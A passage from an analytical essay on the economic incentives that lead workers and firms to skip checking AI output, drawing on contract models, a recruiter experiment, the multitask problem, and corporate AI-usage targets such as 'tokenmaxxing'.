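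If workers skip checks because they gain too little from checking, an employer could pay them to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argue that this becomes harder as AI gets better, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates their result and extends it to many more ways of paying people.

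Suppose checking an output costs a worker $5 in time and effort and always reveals any error. Her employer offers her a bonus for each error she finds. If one output in 20 is wrong, she has to check 20 on average to find an error, so the bonus must be at least $100 to cover her costs. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it must be at least $5,000.

The employer would pay the larger bonus much less often, so its average spending would stay at $5 per output. However, the worker might dislike going hundreds of outputs without a bonus, and she might be tempted to report errors that aren't there.

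Getting the worker to check becomes more expensive when the employer can't tell whether she found an error and sees only whether the final output is right. The employer then has to pay her for correct outputs, most of which would have been correct without her. With one error in 20, she gets paid 95% of the time if she never checks. Checking raises that to 100%, so the payment must again be $100 for the extra 5% to cover the $5 a check costs her. But now the employer pays it for every correct output. With one error in 1,000, the employer must pay $5,000 for every correct output to get her to make a $5 check.

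In general, if p is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, the payment must be at least $5/p. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay rises in proportion to 1/p whenever pay is a linear function of the number of correct outputs. Random spot checks don't avoid the problem, because most of the outputs the employer inspects would be right even if the worker hadn't checked them.

Now suppose each output is a loan report in which an error would cost the bank $500,000. If one report in 1,000 contains an error, a check saves the bank $500 on average and costs the analyst $5. Both could be better off if the bank paid her to check. But if the bank can pay only for correct reports, it has to pay $5,000 to gain $500, so it accepts the occasional error. If these payments come on top of what the bank would have spent anyway, it stops paying for checks once fewer than about one report in 316 contains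 an error.

When one report in 20 is wrong, a bank that already pays $100 for each report could get workers to check at no extra cost by paying the $100 only if the report is correct. It could not do this if the payment had to be $5,000, because it does not already pay that much for a report.

The result also depends on pay never falling below zero. If the bank could fine the analyst $5,000 for each wrong report, she would check every one, and the bank would only have to add $5 to her pay to cover her effort. Most employees couldn't pay such fines, and few would take a job that imposed them. But an employer can dismiss someone, and a well-paid employee may have far more than a bonus to lose. The paradox should therefore be weaker for a senior banker than for someone paid a few cents an item to label data online, which is closer to the work Yin and colleagues had in mind.

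Their proof for more complicated schemes, such as a large bonus for a perfect month, is also less alarming. Pay must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, but for a worker who cares only about average pay, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from one in 20 to one in 1,000, that minimum grows by a factor of about 2.3, while the simple payment grows by a factor of 50. It is a separate question whether a practical scheme could come close to the minimum.

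The employer learns too little from a correct output. To get around this obstacle, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for workers to find, a remedy discussed in a later section.

A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which its own note describes as partly AI-generated, says that when oversight costs too much, an employer might rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Relying on AI alone would look careless to an outsider, and sometimes it would be careless. When the bank in the example gives up on checking, it counts its own $500,000 loss but may not count the borrower's loss from a wrong decision.

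### When employers stop paying for care

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists, describes how AI can make careful work easier to do but more expensive for an employer. The argument depends on AI saving more effort for people who do a passable job than for people who do a careful one, and it doesn't require AI errors to become rare.

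In their model, a worker can make a high or a low effort. High effort always produces good output, and low effort produces it with probability q. The employer sees the output but not the effort, and can't pay less than zero. If c_H is what high effort costs the worker and c_L is what low effort costs her, the employer must pay at least this much for good output to make her choose high effort:

(c_H − c_L) / (1 − q)

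The pay that the employer has to offer depends on the difference between the two costs. If AI reduces c_L by more than it reduces c_H, the difference grows and the employer has to pay more.

Suppose a good report is worth $100 to a bank. Careful work costs the analyst $20 in effort and always produces a good report. Quick work costs her $10 and produces one 80% of the time. The bank must pay $50 per good report to get careful work. AI then cuts the cost of careful work to $18 and of quick work to $4, but the bank must now pay $70 per good report to get careful work, because working quickly saves the analyst $14 instead of $10.

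The bank could instead accept quick work and pay her just enough to keep her. If her next-best job is worth $29 to her, the choice looks like this:

| Job | Average pay per report | Worker's gain after effort | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, before AI | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| Quick, before AI | $39 | $29 | $41 |
| Careful, with AI | $70 | $52 | $30 |
| Quick, with AI | $33 | $29 | $47 |

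The bank prefers the careful job before AI and the quick one with AI. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy Fahn and colleagues' assumptions and reproduce one of the paper's less obvious results, that both sides end up worse off than before, the analyst by $1 and the bank by $3. Careful work with AI would produce the most total value, $82 compared with $76 for quick work, but the bank doesn't want it because too much of that value would go to the analyst.

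In this account, the bank has decided to stop paying for careful work and has designed the analyst's job accordingly, so she isn't neglecting her duties when she skips a check. Fahn and colleagues expect such employers to replace jobs that involve judgement and responsibility for quality with narrower, more standardised ones.

Colliard and Zhao (2025) study a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*. In their model, better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker earns more. Fahn and colleagues add that an employer may respond by no longer trying to get the worker to put in effort, in which case the worker loses the extra pay.

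Fahn and colleagues' argument depends on which kind of work AI makes easier. They cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped weaker workers most, and infer that it mainly reduces the effort of reaching an acceptable standard. That seems plausible for a tool that writes a first draft. But a tool that found the source of every figure in the draft would mostly save effort for people who check, and by the same formula it would make careful work cheaper for the employer.

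### The recruiter experiment

These models show that people could have good reasons to skip checks. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people do put in less effort when they have better AI.

He started from a simple model of his own, in which a recruiter can either accept an AI system's recommendation or make an effort and be certain of the right answer. Suppose she thinks the effort is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the system is right 75% of the time, she makes the effort and is always right. If it is right 92% of the time, she accepts its recommendations and is wrong in 8% of cases, so a better system can lead to worse decisions. Improving the system further reduces her errors, and with a perfect system she is always right again.

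For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided which candidates to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

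He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with a perfect system, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate their system was. They assessed four applications without it and eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the main results, and the recruiters got no feedback on them. All four groups could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

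The recruiters had to click buttons to reveal parts of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure effort by their clicks as well as their time. On average, recruiters with the 75% system put in more effort and spent longer on the applications than those with the 85% system. They were also less likely to accept the system's recommendations automatically, and their assessments were more accurate. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

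HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". They look less so in the figures that Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out from the paper's regression results:

| AI system | Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 75% | 75.4% |
| About 85% accurate | 85% | 74.4% |

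The gap between the two groups with imperfect AI is one percentage point, or about a third of an application out of 32. Dell'Acqua's other main measure also included recruiters' confidence in each decision. Collins notes that the difference on that measure was only just statistically significant, and only after Dell'Acqua added further controls. He expects this difference would disappear if someone repeated the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

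The larger gap is between the recruiters with the better system, who were right 74% of the time, and the system itself. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. On average, each recruiter must have changed about three more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Collins comments that these recruiters didn't defer to the system enough.

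So the experiment supports the first half of the incentive argument much better than the second. The recruiters did make less effort with a better system, but there is little sign that this did any damage, because they had little to contribute. Without AI they were right 72% of the time, less often than either system, whereas Dell'Acqua's model assumes that someone who makes an effort is always right. He says his argument still holds if effort only improves accuracy, but for many of these recruiters it may not have done even that. Their checking also sometimes spoiled a correct answer, which Huang and colleagues' model assumes never happens.

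The experiment also doesn't show whether the recruiters were saving effort rationally or trusting AI too much, but some of its features favour the first explanation. The recruiters knew their system's accuracy and had practised with it, so they were less likely than most office workers to misjudge its reliability. They also had less to gain from checking the better system. If the $20 bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the 32 applications, correcting all of the 75% system's errors would have earned a recruiter about $5, compared with $3 for the 85% system.

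But Dell'Acqua, as Collins points out, described the two systems differently. He told one group that their system had performed "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and the other that theirs had performed "well" and had made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the words affected people more than the percentages did. If he is right, some recruiters may have relaxed because the better system sounded more impressive, which is closer to over-trust than to a calculation about effort.

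The low accuracy of recruiters with the better system doesn't settle the matter, because a person can accept some recommendations too readily and reject others for bad reasons. The experiment would have shown how much incentives mattered if every recruiter had received the same system and description, and some had been paid more for accuracy. Dell'Acqua instead varied the system and its description together and offered everyone the same bonus.

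## The view that employers reward AI use more than care

An employer can unintentionally discourage checking by rewarding something else that takes up the same hours. If the bank analyst's manager counts the reports she finishes each week, every half-hour she spends checking one delays the next. Supporters of this view argue that employers have recently made matters worse by rewarding staff for using AI. They think this could explain a good deal of unchecked work, even among people who neither over-trust AI nor dislike effort.

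In the models of the last section, employers often found it too expensive to pay for care. On this view, they already reward AI use, and the reward draws workers away from checking. If this is right, a firm could get more care simply by withdrawing the reward.

### The multitask problem

Rewarding workers for the easily measured part of a job draws their effort away from the parts that are harder to measure. Economists call this the multitask problem, and the standard account of it is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a factory pays its workers by the piece. If quality is harder to measure than quantity, the workers may make more goods of lower quality. In another, a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't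 measure. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

Economists had mostly modelled workers with a single task, who work harder when the reward is bigger. When a job has several tasks, the reward also affects how workers divide their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly consider a worker who cares how much effort she makes in total but not how it is split between tasks. She will put her effort wherever it pays most, so a bigger reward for one task takes effort away from the others.

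They conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer could measure part of the job accurately. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for time. This may be why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary.

Suppose a software engineer works 40 hours a week. With AI's help, she takes one hour to make a change to her firm's software and one hour to review it. The firm pays her $50 for each change. Each change is worth $150 to the firm, minus the cost of its faults, which averages $20 if she reviews the change and $100 if she doesn't.

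| Each week | She reviews every change | She reviews none |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 20 | 40 |
| Engineer's pay | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Value of the changes before faults | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected cost of faults | $400 | $4,000 |
| Firm's gain before pay | $2,600 | $2,000 |
| Firm's gain after pay | $1,600 | $0 |

She doubles her pay by skipping review, and the firm is left with nothing. She may know exactly how faulty the changes are.

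If the firm paid her a flat $1,000 a week and asked her to review her work, she would have no financial reason to skip it. If it instead deducted 30% of the cost of faults from her pay, she would earn $880 a week by reviewing every change and $800 by reviewing none, but the firm would have to trace each fault to the person who made it. Paying her for each review would probably not help, because the firm can count approvals but can't easily tell whether she read anything.

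Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. One engineer could earn a bonus for each change, while another reviews the changes on a fixed salary. The reviewer would then have no reason to hurry, though she might receive more changes than she could read.

AI can make the problem worse by helping engineers make changes faster without speeding up review as much. Suppose that before AI, the engineer spent three hours making each change and one hour reviewing it. Skipping review would then have raised her pay by only a third. Now that she can make a change in one hour, skipping review doubles her pay. If AI cut the time to make a change to 15 minutes, skipping review would multiply her pay by five. A pay scheme could therefore become much more harmful even if the firm never changed it.

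If an unreviewed change takes her 15 minutes, though, the firm might also prefer her to skip the review. She could make 160 unreviewed changes a week, worth $8,000 to the firm before her pay, or 32 reviewed ones, worth $4,160. This comparison assumes the firm has 160 useful changes for her to make each week. It also leaves out any harm that faults cause customers, which matters in deciding whether the delegation is careless.

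### Promotion contests

Most software companies pay engineers a salary rather than a fee for each code change, and an engineer who wants more money usually has to win a promotion, often in competition with colleagues.

Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled jobs as contests with fixed prizes, where the winner gets the same amount whether she wins narrowly or easily. They use the model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple the day she becomes president, although her skills can't have tripled overnight. The president's salary also gives everyone below her a reason to get better at their jobs. A firm may prefer a contest because it can often see who did better more cheaply than it can measure what each person produced.

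With two equally able contestants, each improves her expected performance until:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's pay, and μ is the level of skill a contestant chooses. C′(μ) is the cost of raising that level slightly, and g(0) measures how much doing so improves her chance of winning. A larger gap in pay makes people try harder. When luck matters more, g(0) is smaller, so the firm has to offer a larger gap to get the same effort.

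Lazear and Rosen show that such a contest can be as efficient as paying by the piece if workers don't mind risk. But their contestants produce a single kind of output, and whoever produces more wins. If the firm can see only how many changes an engineer makes, it will have the multitask problem again.

Suppose two engineers want the same promotion, and their manager will choose whoever makes more changes. If both review their work, each makes 20 changes a week and has an even chance. If only one stops reviewing, she makes 40 and wins. So each does better by skipping review, whatever the other does. If both skip it, their chances are even again, but the firm's weekly gain from their work, before pay, falls from $5,200 to $4,000.

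A promotion contest is harder than piece rates on an engineer who cares about quality. Piece rates would let her keep reviewing if she accepted lower pay, but in the contest she loses the promotion to a colleague who doesn't review, and that colleague may then supervise her work.

Faults can also appear too late to affect the decision. If the manager decides in the summer and a fault from the spring is found in the autumn, the engineer responsible may already have been promoted and moved to another team, leaving someone else to repair it.

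Real managers seldom rely on one number. Colleagues often know whose work keeps breaking, and an engineer who wants a second promotion is still answerable for the work that earned her the first. How much this protects a firm depends on whether managers can recognise good work, which AI may be making harder. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Europe and the Americas. More than half said AI made them look more experienced than they were, and 64% had used it to complete work they couldn't have done alone. These are workers' own impressions, so the survey doesn't show whether their managers were fooled.

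### What Accenture and Meta did

In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, attributes this to an internal email and people familiar with the matter. Use of the firm's main AI tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" that summer, and the firm had begun recording how often some senior employees logged in each week. The policy exempted staff in 12 European countries, those working on US federal contracts, and some joint ventures.

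Accenture's public statement was much less specific. The company told the Financial Times that its strategy "requires the adoption of the latest tools and technologies", and gave Fortune a similar answer (Burleigh, 2026, *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*). Neither answer, as quoted, mentions promotions.

Logging in once a week takes very little time, so this measure by itself could hardly leave a manager too busy to check her work. She could open the tool, close it and carry on as before. The measure would do more harm if she felt she had to use the tool for real work to be safe.

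Other firms have asked for different evidence of AI use. Burleigh reports that KPMG planned to assess employees' use of AI in annual reviews, and that Ring, Amazon's home-security business, required applicants for promotion to explain how they used it. An explanation at least lets a manager ask whether the work was good.

The evidence on Meta is more disputed. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that their reviews would cover "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). In January, Fortune (2026) described internal documents about a new review system called Checkpoint, which would sort employees into four groups and reward output over effort. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was changing its reviews to put more emphasis on "rewarding outstanding performance".

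The Information, a technology news site, then reported that the system would evaluate developers on their AI usage. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton denied this, telling IT Brew for *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* that the company bases reviews on the "impact generated by these tools", not usage. The phrase "AI-driven impact" in Gale's memo fits that account.

Judging staff by impact instead of AI usage should reduce waste, because an engineer can increase her usage by giving AI pointless work, but to show impact she needs a result that somebody values. It won't necessarily make staff more careful, because managers may judge impact by what they can see, such as the number of new features. An engineer who skips review to launch more features would then look better until the faults appeared.

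### Tokenmaxxing

Companies meter and pay for AI use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. By the spring of 2026, technology workers had a word, "tokenmaxxing", for using as many tokens as possible to look productive.

The best-known example is from Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard of AI use from company data. It covered more than 85,000 staff and displayed the top 250 users, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost over $1.4 million at the price Munis used. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

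The leaderboard closed two days after The Information reported on it in April. A notice on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down "at their discretion" and that the company hadn't asked them to. Gergely Orosz instead writes in *The Pulse*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media. Meta didn't create this leaderboard, so it is weak evidence of what the company rewarded, though Meta also had an official dashboard of engineers' token use.

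Gergely Orosz found similar behaviour elsewhere by talking to engineers he doesn't name. One at Microsoft, worried about looking like someone who "uses too little AI", asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to use, and gave it tasks that would have been quicker by hand. At Salesforce, a tool showed the minimum the company expected each engineer to spend on AI. Some engineers asked AI to build things unrelated to their jobs, and many looked up their colleagues' spending so they could aim slightly above the average.

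At first, some executives encouraged heavy use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was five to ten times more productive. "Keep doing it. No limit," he said. He later wrote in a memo that token usage alone "is not a measure of impact of any kind", according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*.

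By then Meta was worried about the cost of its employees' AI use. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) relays a June report, based on a staff memo, that the company would set budgets and limits. According to The Decoder, the memo warned that internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026. Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month for each coding tool, which the programmer Willison (2026) called "much more sensible" than leaderboards.

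Tokenmaxxing was fading across corporate America by late July, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press story. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month for each developer, a company with 20,000 developers would spend $4 million a month.

### Surveys of workers and managers

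Two surveys suggest that pressure to use AI also affects people who don't write software, but companies that sell workplace software paid for both.

Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees in the United States and published the results in September 2026. It found that 48% at least sometimes exaggerated their AI use or skill to colleagues or managers. According to *O que é IA performática?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, 45% felt pressure to use AI without being confident that they could use it well. Andrea Derler, who leads research at Visier, told ITPro for its article *Faking it* that workers were more likely to exaggerate if their employers had set AI mandates or if they thought their AI use affected how managers judged them.

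People who exaggerate how much they use AI have less AI output to check than their managers suppose, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about carelessness. The 45% figure is more relevant, because people who use AI for work they aren't confident doing with it may also be bad at finding its mistakes, even when they try.

Such admissions may also have become less common. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 working adults in the United States for WalkMe, another software company. The share who admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026. WalkMe's question was narrower than Visier's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

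For the other survey, the software company monday.com commissioned Nielsen to ask 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore what they reward. The Business Times' *Performance appraisals* reports that 87% had changed how they evaluated staff. Of those, 75% rewarded how often someone used AI, while 63% gave more weight to critical thinking.

This is the closest thing here to direct evidence that employers reward AI use more than care, but the gap is only 12 percentage points. At least 38% of the managers who had changed their evaluations must have given more weight to both AI use and critical thinking. Critical thinking also covers more than checking, and a manager who didn't give it more weight may already have valued it highly.

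Half of the managers surveyed said they now spent more time reviewing and guiding their team's work, so some of the checking may have moved from workers to managers. Chris Jordan, a regional vice-president at monday.com, thinks rewarding frequent use is a mistake, partly because it leaves managers with more AI output to check. He recommends recording who made each decision and what AI contributed. His company sells software for organising work, so it could benefit from this advice.

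### Why employers set targets

Employers have reasons to push staff to use AI even if they know that usage is a poor measure of good work. Employees have to spend time learning a new tool at the start, while much of the benefit goes to the firm later. Experienced employees who already work well without AI have particularly little reason to start.

Three executives at large accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners had been harder to persuade to use AI than junior staff. If those seniors distrust AI because they tried a poor system two years ago, making them try a current one could help them judge how far to trust it. But reluctance can also be justified. The Irish Times quotes two people familiar with Accenture's policy who called some of the firm's tools "broken slop generators".

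A target can also move staff to company-approved tools. Employees who use their own AI accounts may put confidential data where the company can't protect it. Roy Akerman of the security company Silverfort told IT Brew that he liked mandates for this reason. Joshua Brown, head of security at Spektrum Labs, was more worried that employees would use AI improperly to get a good review, and he wanted employers to say what they expected AI to achieve.

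Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, makes the broadest case for tokenmaxxing. She says in The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* that companies need employees to become enthusiastic about a technology that will change how they work, and that tokenmaxxing helps. By this argument, some wasted tokens are part of training employees.

Shopify's experience gives it some support. The software company built a leaderboard of AI use in 2025, when many developers were still experimenting with AI. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing with their tokens, and the company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Gergely Orosz thinks this worked well, partly because anyone wasting tokens would have had to explain it to Thawar. These arguments justify getting people to try AI, but they do much less to justify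 promoting whoever uses it most.

### Carelessness or waste

Most of the behaviour engineers described to Gergely Orosz was wasteful rather than careless. The Microsoft engineer, for example, threw the prototypes away, so faults in them could do no harm and nobody needed to check them.

The engineer in the earlier example, who was paid for each change, earned more only by finishing changes that the firm used. An engineer with a token target doesn't have to finish anything. She can run an agent overnight on a useless project, which leaves her almost as much time for checking. She could even use up tokens by asking AI to review her code again, which might catch a mistake.

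A usage target could still lead to neglect if people met it by using AI on real work. The Microsoft engineer also used an agent for tasks that were faster by hand, which leaves more AI output to check and less time to check it. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* reports a survey by the company JobAssist in which 52% of workers said they had used AI when they believed they could finish the task faster without it. This makes it plausible that AI use takes time away from checking, but JobAssist's figures concern speed and usefulness and don't show whether anyone checked less.

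The most direct evidence of carelessness in these accounts comes from one unnamed developer at Meta. The developer told Gergely Orosz that careless AI code generation seemed to have caused some outages, as if a colleague had cared more about producing a lot of code than about its quality. The multitask problem predicts this. But the developer was guessing at the colleague's motives and gave no figures on whether outages had become more common.

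Gergely Orosz has defended leaderboards as a cheap way to discover new ways of working. Yet a column in Deccan Herald quotes his warning that engineers at large technology companies increasingly risk their careers if they don't use more AI, "regardless of output quality". Engineers who believe this may neglect quality even where their company says it doesn't score usage.

When companies retreated from tokenmaxxing, executives complained mainly that they were spending too much and getting too little for it, so the retreat doesn't show that the practice made work unsafe either. Companies have reasons not to publicise faults in their own software, so their silence about safety doesn't show that nothing went wrong. To find out, someone would have to compare faults in similar teams with and without usage targets. A later section examines Amazon, which left a fuller record and had targets, leaderboards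 and outages in the same period.

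## Why managers and AI sellers encourage confidence in AI

The bank analyst's confidence in AI is worth money to people who will never read her loan report. The company that sells the system earns more if the bank uses it more. The bank's executives look up to date, which may please shareholders. If the report is wrong, the bank loses money on a bad loan or turns down a sound borrower.

These people have more reason to tell the analyst what AI can do than how long its work takes to check, even if none of them lies to her or wants her to be careless.

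### Sellers earn more when people use more

Many AI companies charge business customers by the token, so they earn more when customers use more, and checking by hand can limit use. A bank analyst who spends half an hour checking each AI-drafted report can finish at most 16 in an eight-hour day. If she checks none and each draft takes two minutes to arrive, she could send out 240. A bank with a use for that many reports would buy far more AI if its analysts didn't check them. But the seller would also gain if the bank paid for a second AI system to check the first.

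In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. He compared such a person to a chip designer who insisted on using paper and pencil, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*. Nvidia sells chips that AI companies use to produce tokens, so it benefits when their customers buy more tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in fiscal 2026, to $215.9 billion.

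Jensen Huang seems to believe what he says. When an interviewer asked whether Nvidia spent about $2 billion a year on tokens for its own engineers, he answered, "We're trying to," according to R&D World. The previous November, he had heard that some Nvidia managers were telling staff to use less AI, and asked, "Are you insane?" Fortune (2025) reported that he told employees that if AI didn't yet work for a task, they should "use it until it does." He also asked them to help improve it, which they can do only if they notice its mistakes. So he wasn't telling anyone to stop checking, but his $250,000 target measures spending rather than the quality of the work.

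### What sellers' contracts exclude

AI companies are more cautious in their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 make the customer responsible for judging the output, and limit what the seller pays if something goes wrong:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must judge the output | The customer, including where a person should review it | The customer, who is "solely responsible" |
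| Promise that output is accurate | None | None |
| Customer's lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| Usual limit on what the seller pays | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The customer's payments for the past 12 months |
| Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | Seller defends the customer, outside the limit | Seller defends the customer, outside the limit |

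Suppose the bank pays $100,000 a year for AI and loses $500,000 on a loan because of a wrong figure in a draft. It would struggle to make a claim, since neither seller promised accuracy. Even if it won, it would normally recover no more than $100,000. The bank would have better protection if someone sued it for copyright infringement in the draft. Sellers evidently accept some of their customers' risks, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

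These terms are defensible because the bank knows whether a draft is for a meeting or for a large loan, and the seller doesn't. The bank is therefore better placed to decide how much checking each draft needs, and making it bear the loss gives it a reason to check.

The sellers also warn their customers. Anthropic has them acknowledge that they shouldn't rely on factual claims in the output without checking them independently. OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT for Healthcare, in its *Service terms*, to always verify the information it gives them. If the analyst followed Anthropic's advice literally, she would check every factual claim in the loan report.

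But the person who accepts a contract for the bank is unlikely to be the one who uses the system, so the analyst may have heard Jensen Huang's remark about tokens and never seen the warning. The contracts show who bears the loss from her mistakes, but they aren't evidence that sales talk caused any of them.

### Failing with the crowd

An executive who privately doubts AI may still buy it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring their own information, because a manager who fails along with everyone else looks less foolish than one who fails alone.

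In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and doesn't know which. Each gets private evidence about whether the investment will pay off, but only an able manager's evidence is informative. Observers see what both managers chose and how the investment turned out, then judge how able each is.

Suppose half of all bank executives are able, and AI is equally likely to pay off or fail. Able executives all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time. The others see evidence that is no better than a coin toss. The first executive invests, which implies favourable evidence. The second has private evidence that AI will fail, which cancels out the first executive's evidence and leaves her thinking the odds are even.

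If observers take her decision as a sign of what she privately knew, these are the chances they will give that she is able:

| Second executive's choice | If AI pays off | If AI fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests as well | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Holds back | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Her reputation drops only from 50% to 46% if she invests and AI fails, because two able executives could have made the same mistake, but it drops to 13% if she holds back and AI succeeds. She gains little even from being right alone, since a disagreement means that at least one of the two isn't able. She therefore invests, and observers who understand her motives learn nothing from her choice. Her reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than the 33% she could expect from holding back.

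Scharfstein and Stein thought this result depended on able managers tending to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that it usually doesn't. The second manager will copy the first even when able managers make their mistakes independently, as long as success seemed a little more likely than failure to begin with.

An executive may invest in AI even when she expects it to lose her employer money. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of making her bank $1 million and a 40% chance of losing it $2 million. On average, the bank would lose $200,000. But if she cares only about her reputation, she will invest, because she has a 60% chance of looking right.

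Herding can also slow the adoption of AI, because an executive may copy another's decision against it. And copying protects her only when others fail in the same way. If several banks buy AI and it disappoints them all, she can point to the others, but not if hers is the only one to lose money because nobody read the loan reports. Herding therefore explains why banks buy AI better than it explains why they would leave its output unchecked, unless their rivals also do so.

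The Business Times reports that 78% of the 200 Singapore managers in the monday.com survey said that watching competitors adopt AI pushed them to act. Herding could explain that answer, but so could ordinary competition. A bank has to respond if its rivals can process loans more cheaply, and their decision to adopt AI may be evidence that it works. Fear for one's reputation is closer to Scharfstein and Stein's idea. Only 17% said they feared being judged for not using AI, though that was double the average across the markets surveyed, and managers may not like to admit to such a fear.

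### What companies tell investors

Executives also have to please shareholders. Brandenburger and Polak, in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, modelled managers who care about the current share price and found that they may do what the market expects even when they have better information. If investors expect a bank to use AI, its executives have a reason to adopt it or to exaggerate how much they use it.

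Regulators call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought cases against two investment advisers. Fortune (2024) reports that the SEC accused Delphia of falsely claiming to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions of falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the charges, according to CFO Brew (2024).

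Individuals can face heavier penalties. In a later settlement, a chief executive paid more than $460,000 and accepted a five-year ban from the securities industry, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that some company officers have faced criminal charges as well as the SEC's civil ones.

These cases show that some companies thought they could gain by exaggerating, but they have little to do with over-trust at work. The two advisers misled their clients about whether the firms used AI as advertised, not about how often to check a draft. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes an August 2026 settlement with the start-up and its founder over alleged misstatements about revenue, valuation and customer demand. An investor could believe all of those claims without having any opinion of how accurate the company's AI was.

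Texas alleged that Pieces Technologies had misled hospitals about the accuracy of the generative AI it sold them. According to an anonymous online tracker of such cases, the company settled without a fine but accepted five years of monitoring. Hospital staff who believed an inflated accuracy figure would have had less reason to check the AI's output. The tracker is a weak source, and its summary doesn't mention whether staff checked less.

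Enforcement also can't stop hype that is true, such as an advertisement that leaves out how long checking takes.

Investors may also mistake companies' enthusiasm for demand. The Week reports that Michael Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market, called tokenmaxxing "management-mandated overconsumption". If he is right, some of AI sellers' growth comes from usage targets, and investors who take that growth as proof that AI is useful will press other companies to adopt it too.

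### More agents, little change in profits

So far most companies can't point to a profit from AI. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). That was close to the 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

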